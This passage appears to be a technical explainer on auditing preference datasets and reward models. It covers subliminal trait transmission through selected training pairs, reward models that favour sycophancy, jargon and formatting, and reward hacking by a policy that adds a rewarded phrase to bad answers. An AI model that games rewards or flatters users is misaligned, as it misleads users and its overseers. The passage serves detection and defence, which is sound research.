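Reading can expose bad pairs, but it can't show that a dataset is free of unwanted effects. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, demonstrate this by selecting ordinary-looking pairs that together teach a specific behavior. They select them much as Blank and colleagues looked for sycophantic pairs in Olmo 3, but with other system prompts, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. If $s$ is the system prompt and $P$ a model's probability for a response, a pair's score is

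$$\log\frac{P(y_w\mid s,x)}{P(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y_l\mid s,x)}{P(y_l\mid x)}$$

Their original dataset contained no Spanish, but a model trained on the highest-scoring pairs answered in Spanish.

Their explanation is that a log-probability is approximately the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response. Most pairs have no visible connection to Spanish, but their vectors still point very slightly towards or away from it, and thousands of slight effects in the same direction add up.

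Suppose each pair pushes a model towards some behavior by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs, the average push has a standard error of 0.1, ten times the effect, so even someone who measured every push exactly couldn't distinguish the effect from noise. Over 100,000 pairs, the pushes add up to about 1,000, roughly three times their standard deviation of 316.

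Aden-Ali and colleagues selected their pairs to produce the effect, but the sycophancy in Olmo 3 appeared without such selection. Methods that examine the whole dataset may help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests one, SALVE, on sets of 25,000 pairs selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to transmit sycophancy or misalignment. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait.

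### Changing one property and scoring again

Once a reward model exists, a developer can change one property of a response and see how the score changes. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it can introduce other changes that also affect the score. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues first add the property, such as jargon, to an answer, then have the model rewrite the result without it. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so changes that the model makes in every rewrite largely cancel out.

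They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The skew rate is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the property. The miscalibration rate is how often the model's ranking of a pair differs from the majority judgment of three people.

A developer needs to know both how often a reward model prefers responses with a given property and how often it disagrees with the majority of human annotators, which is called miscalibration. Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the list version 89.5% of the time on average, but people preferred it about as often, so miscalibration was low. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five properties. Some of it is unavoidable, because a majority of three votes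 is unreliable when people are nearly evenly split.

Language models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs whose rejected response they had rewritten to add one of the properties. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, which is a risk when the added property is always in the rejected response. Ties would instead teach the model to ignore the property. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed both the improvements and the overcorrection.

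### Margin changes and preference flips

DynaCF, published in June 2026, runs this kind of test during training. Fixed rules strip the chosen response of surface features such as Markdown, repetition and confident phrasing, while the rejected response stays the same. If $m$ is the original margin and $m'$ the margin after the edit, the two measures are

$$\Delta=|m-m'|,\qquad F=\mathbb{1}[m'<0]$$

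For example, if a chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 1.5, the margin is 0.5. If the chosen response scores only 1.2 without its headings and bold text, the margin falls to −0.3. The margin change $\Delta$ is then 0.8, and $F$ is 1 because the preference has flipped.

Rewards have no fixed unit, so a change of 0.8 is large only if typical margins are small. $F$ also equals 1 for pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly before the edit, so a developer who wants to know how many preferences depend on formatting should leave those pairs out.

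DynaCF adds the average margin change to a penalty for flips and gives pairs with a high total less weight in training, down to a tenth of the normal weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where the answer with the more elaborate style is right in easy pairs and wrong in hard ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing scores 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
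|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The ordinary 4-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing on hard pairs, although its average looks respectable. DynaCF raised accuracy on these pairs, but only to near chance.

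When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, the smaller model's average fell to 66.4%. Testing a model before it has learned to score responses can't show which shortcuts it will use later.

### Adding and removing a suspected cause

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to propose behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An editor then adds the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

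For one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. Most plausible explanations of a reward are therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed.

The tests mean little if the edits also change other things. To prevent this, He and colleagues first located the passages that showed the behavior and told the editor to edit those. To check the edits, they had two language models rate 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 on how well each edit made the intended change and preserved everything else.

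| Kind of edit | Adding, two judges | Removing, two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by located passages | 9.60 and 9.49 | 9.32 and 9.19 |
| Direct instruction only | 9.38 and 9.44 | 7.97 and 8.43 |
| Random change | 3.17 and 3.33 | 1.82 and 4.21 |

Locating the passages helped mainly with removal. Random changes were bound to score badly because the editor didn't know what behavior to add or remove. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

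A person should also read some of the pairs, because edits can change more than intended, as two published examples show. One tests whether the reward model favors answering a question directly before giving context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of an answer, and its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the original answer contradicted itself about whether cattle can fly, so the new sentence also made the answer clearer. In the other example, the editor added a question about which type of wave the user meant, but also deleted an irrelevant question about the Moon.

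He and colleagues used their findings to build training pairs that counter six suspected shortcuts. Training on these pairs raised one reward model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on a test of resistance to such shortcuts. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the shortcuts accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

### Changing the prompt instead

A developer can also keep the response and change the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) scores each response under its own prompt, unrelated prompts, similar prompts, and a generic instruction. It also uses three rewordings of the original prompt to measure how much scores vary when the request stays the same. If an excellent soup recipe scores nearly as high when paired with a question about tax, the reward model's score probably depends little on the request.

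This can happen with mathematics too. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question generally changed reward models' scores less than deleting parts of the solution. But a solution often restates the problem, so the input may still have contained the information in the deleted question.

### Reversing the suspected correlation

Changing individual responses shows that a feature affects the reward, but not how many wrong rankings it causes. Measuring that number requires held-out pairs in which the feature is no longer associated with the better response.

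In a hypothetical dataset, one response in every pair contains a stock phrase, and that response is the better one 90% of the time. Half of the pairs differ in quality by 1 point and half by 3, whichever response has the phrase. Reward model A measures quality perfectly but adds 2 points for the phrase. It correctly ranks all the pairs in which the better response has the phrase, but only half of those in which the worse one does. Reward model B ignores the phrase but measures quality less accurately, and ranks 90% of pairs correctly.

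| Better response has the phrase in | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50% of pairs | 75% | 90% |
| 10% of pairs, reversed | 55% | 90% |

A developer who looks only at ordinary held-out pairs will choose A. If the policy then learns to add the phrase to bad answers, A will often reward it for doing so.

You can sometimes find this out without new data. Among 1,000 ordinary held-out pairs, about 100 have the phrase in the worse response, and A's accuracy on those is 50%. The standard error for 100 pairs is 5 points, which is small enough to detect the problem here.

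### Varying how much of the data is contaminated

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested how much such correlations harm the policy itself. They built two versions of each of nine datasets, one with a spurious pattern in 10% of examples and the other with it in 90%. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on every version, using supervised training, DPO and KTO (which uses single responses labeled good or bad) separately. They tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of questions than those in training.

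The table shows average accuracy in percent for four of the datasets, with 10% and then 90% contamination.

| Pattern in the chosen responses | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answer between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions about a document: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
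| Questions about a document: "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

More contamination often made little difference. With supervised training, models did much worse when 90% of the example answers were "no answer", presumably because they copied those answers. With DPO, accuracy never fell by more than 3 points on any of the nine datasets. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, with DPO and KTO stronger in mathematics and supervised training stronger on questions about documents.

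The small changes under DPO don't show that it ignores spurious features. A model that learned to insert a needless date into every answer would still get full marks if the answer was right. The versions with 10% contamination also had the pattern on the chosen side, so they weren't clean. Without scores for the models before training, we can't tell whether DPO avoided teaching the models the pattern or just changed them very little. Counting dates in the answers before and after training would have been more informative than measuring accuracy.

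### Comparing the policy before and after training

As a last check, the developer gives the policy the same set of new prompts before and after training and compares the length and formatting of its answers and how often any suspected habit appears. The comparison should also cover behavior the pairs weren't meant to change, such as how often the policy refuses harmless requests or gives in when a user objects.

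The audit of the pairs can suggest what else to measure. In Anthropic's dialogues, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 points. They note that a model trained on these pairs may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and that earlier research found such models becoming overconfident. A developer using this dataset should therefore check how confidently the policy gives wrong answers.

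Detecting small changes in a policy's behavior requires many prompts. A developer needs about 700 independent answers from each version of the policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some behavior from 10% to 15% of answers.

Comparing the policy with its starting point can show that the behavior changed, but not whether the choice of pairs caused the change. The SALVE study also compared its trained models with ones trained on a random subset of the same source data, which shows what the selection added. Training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the change doesn't depend on the labels.
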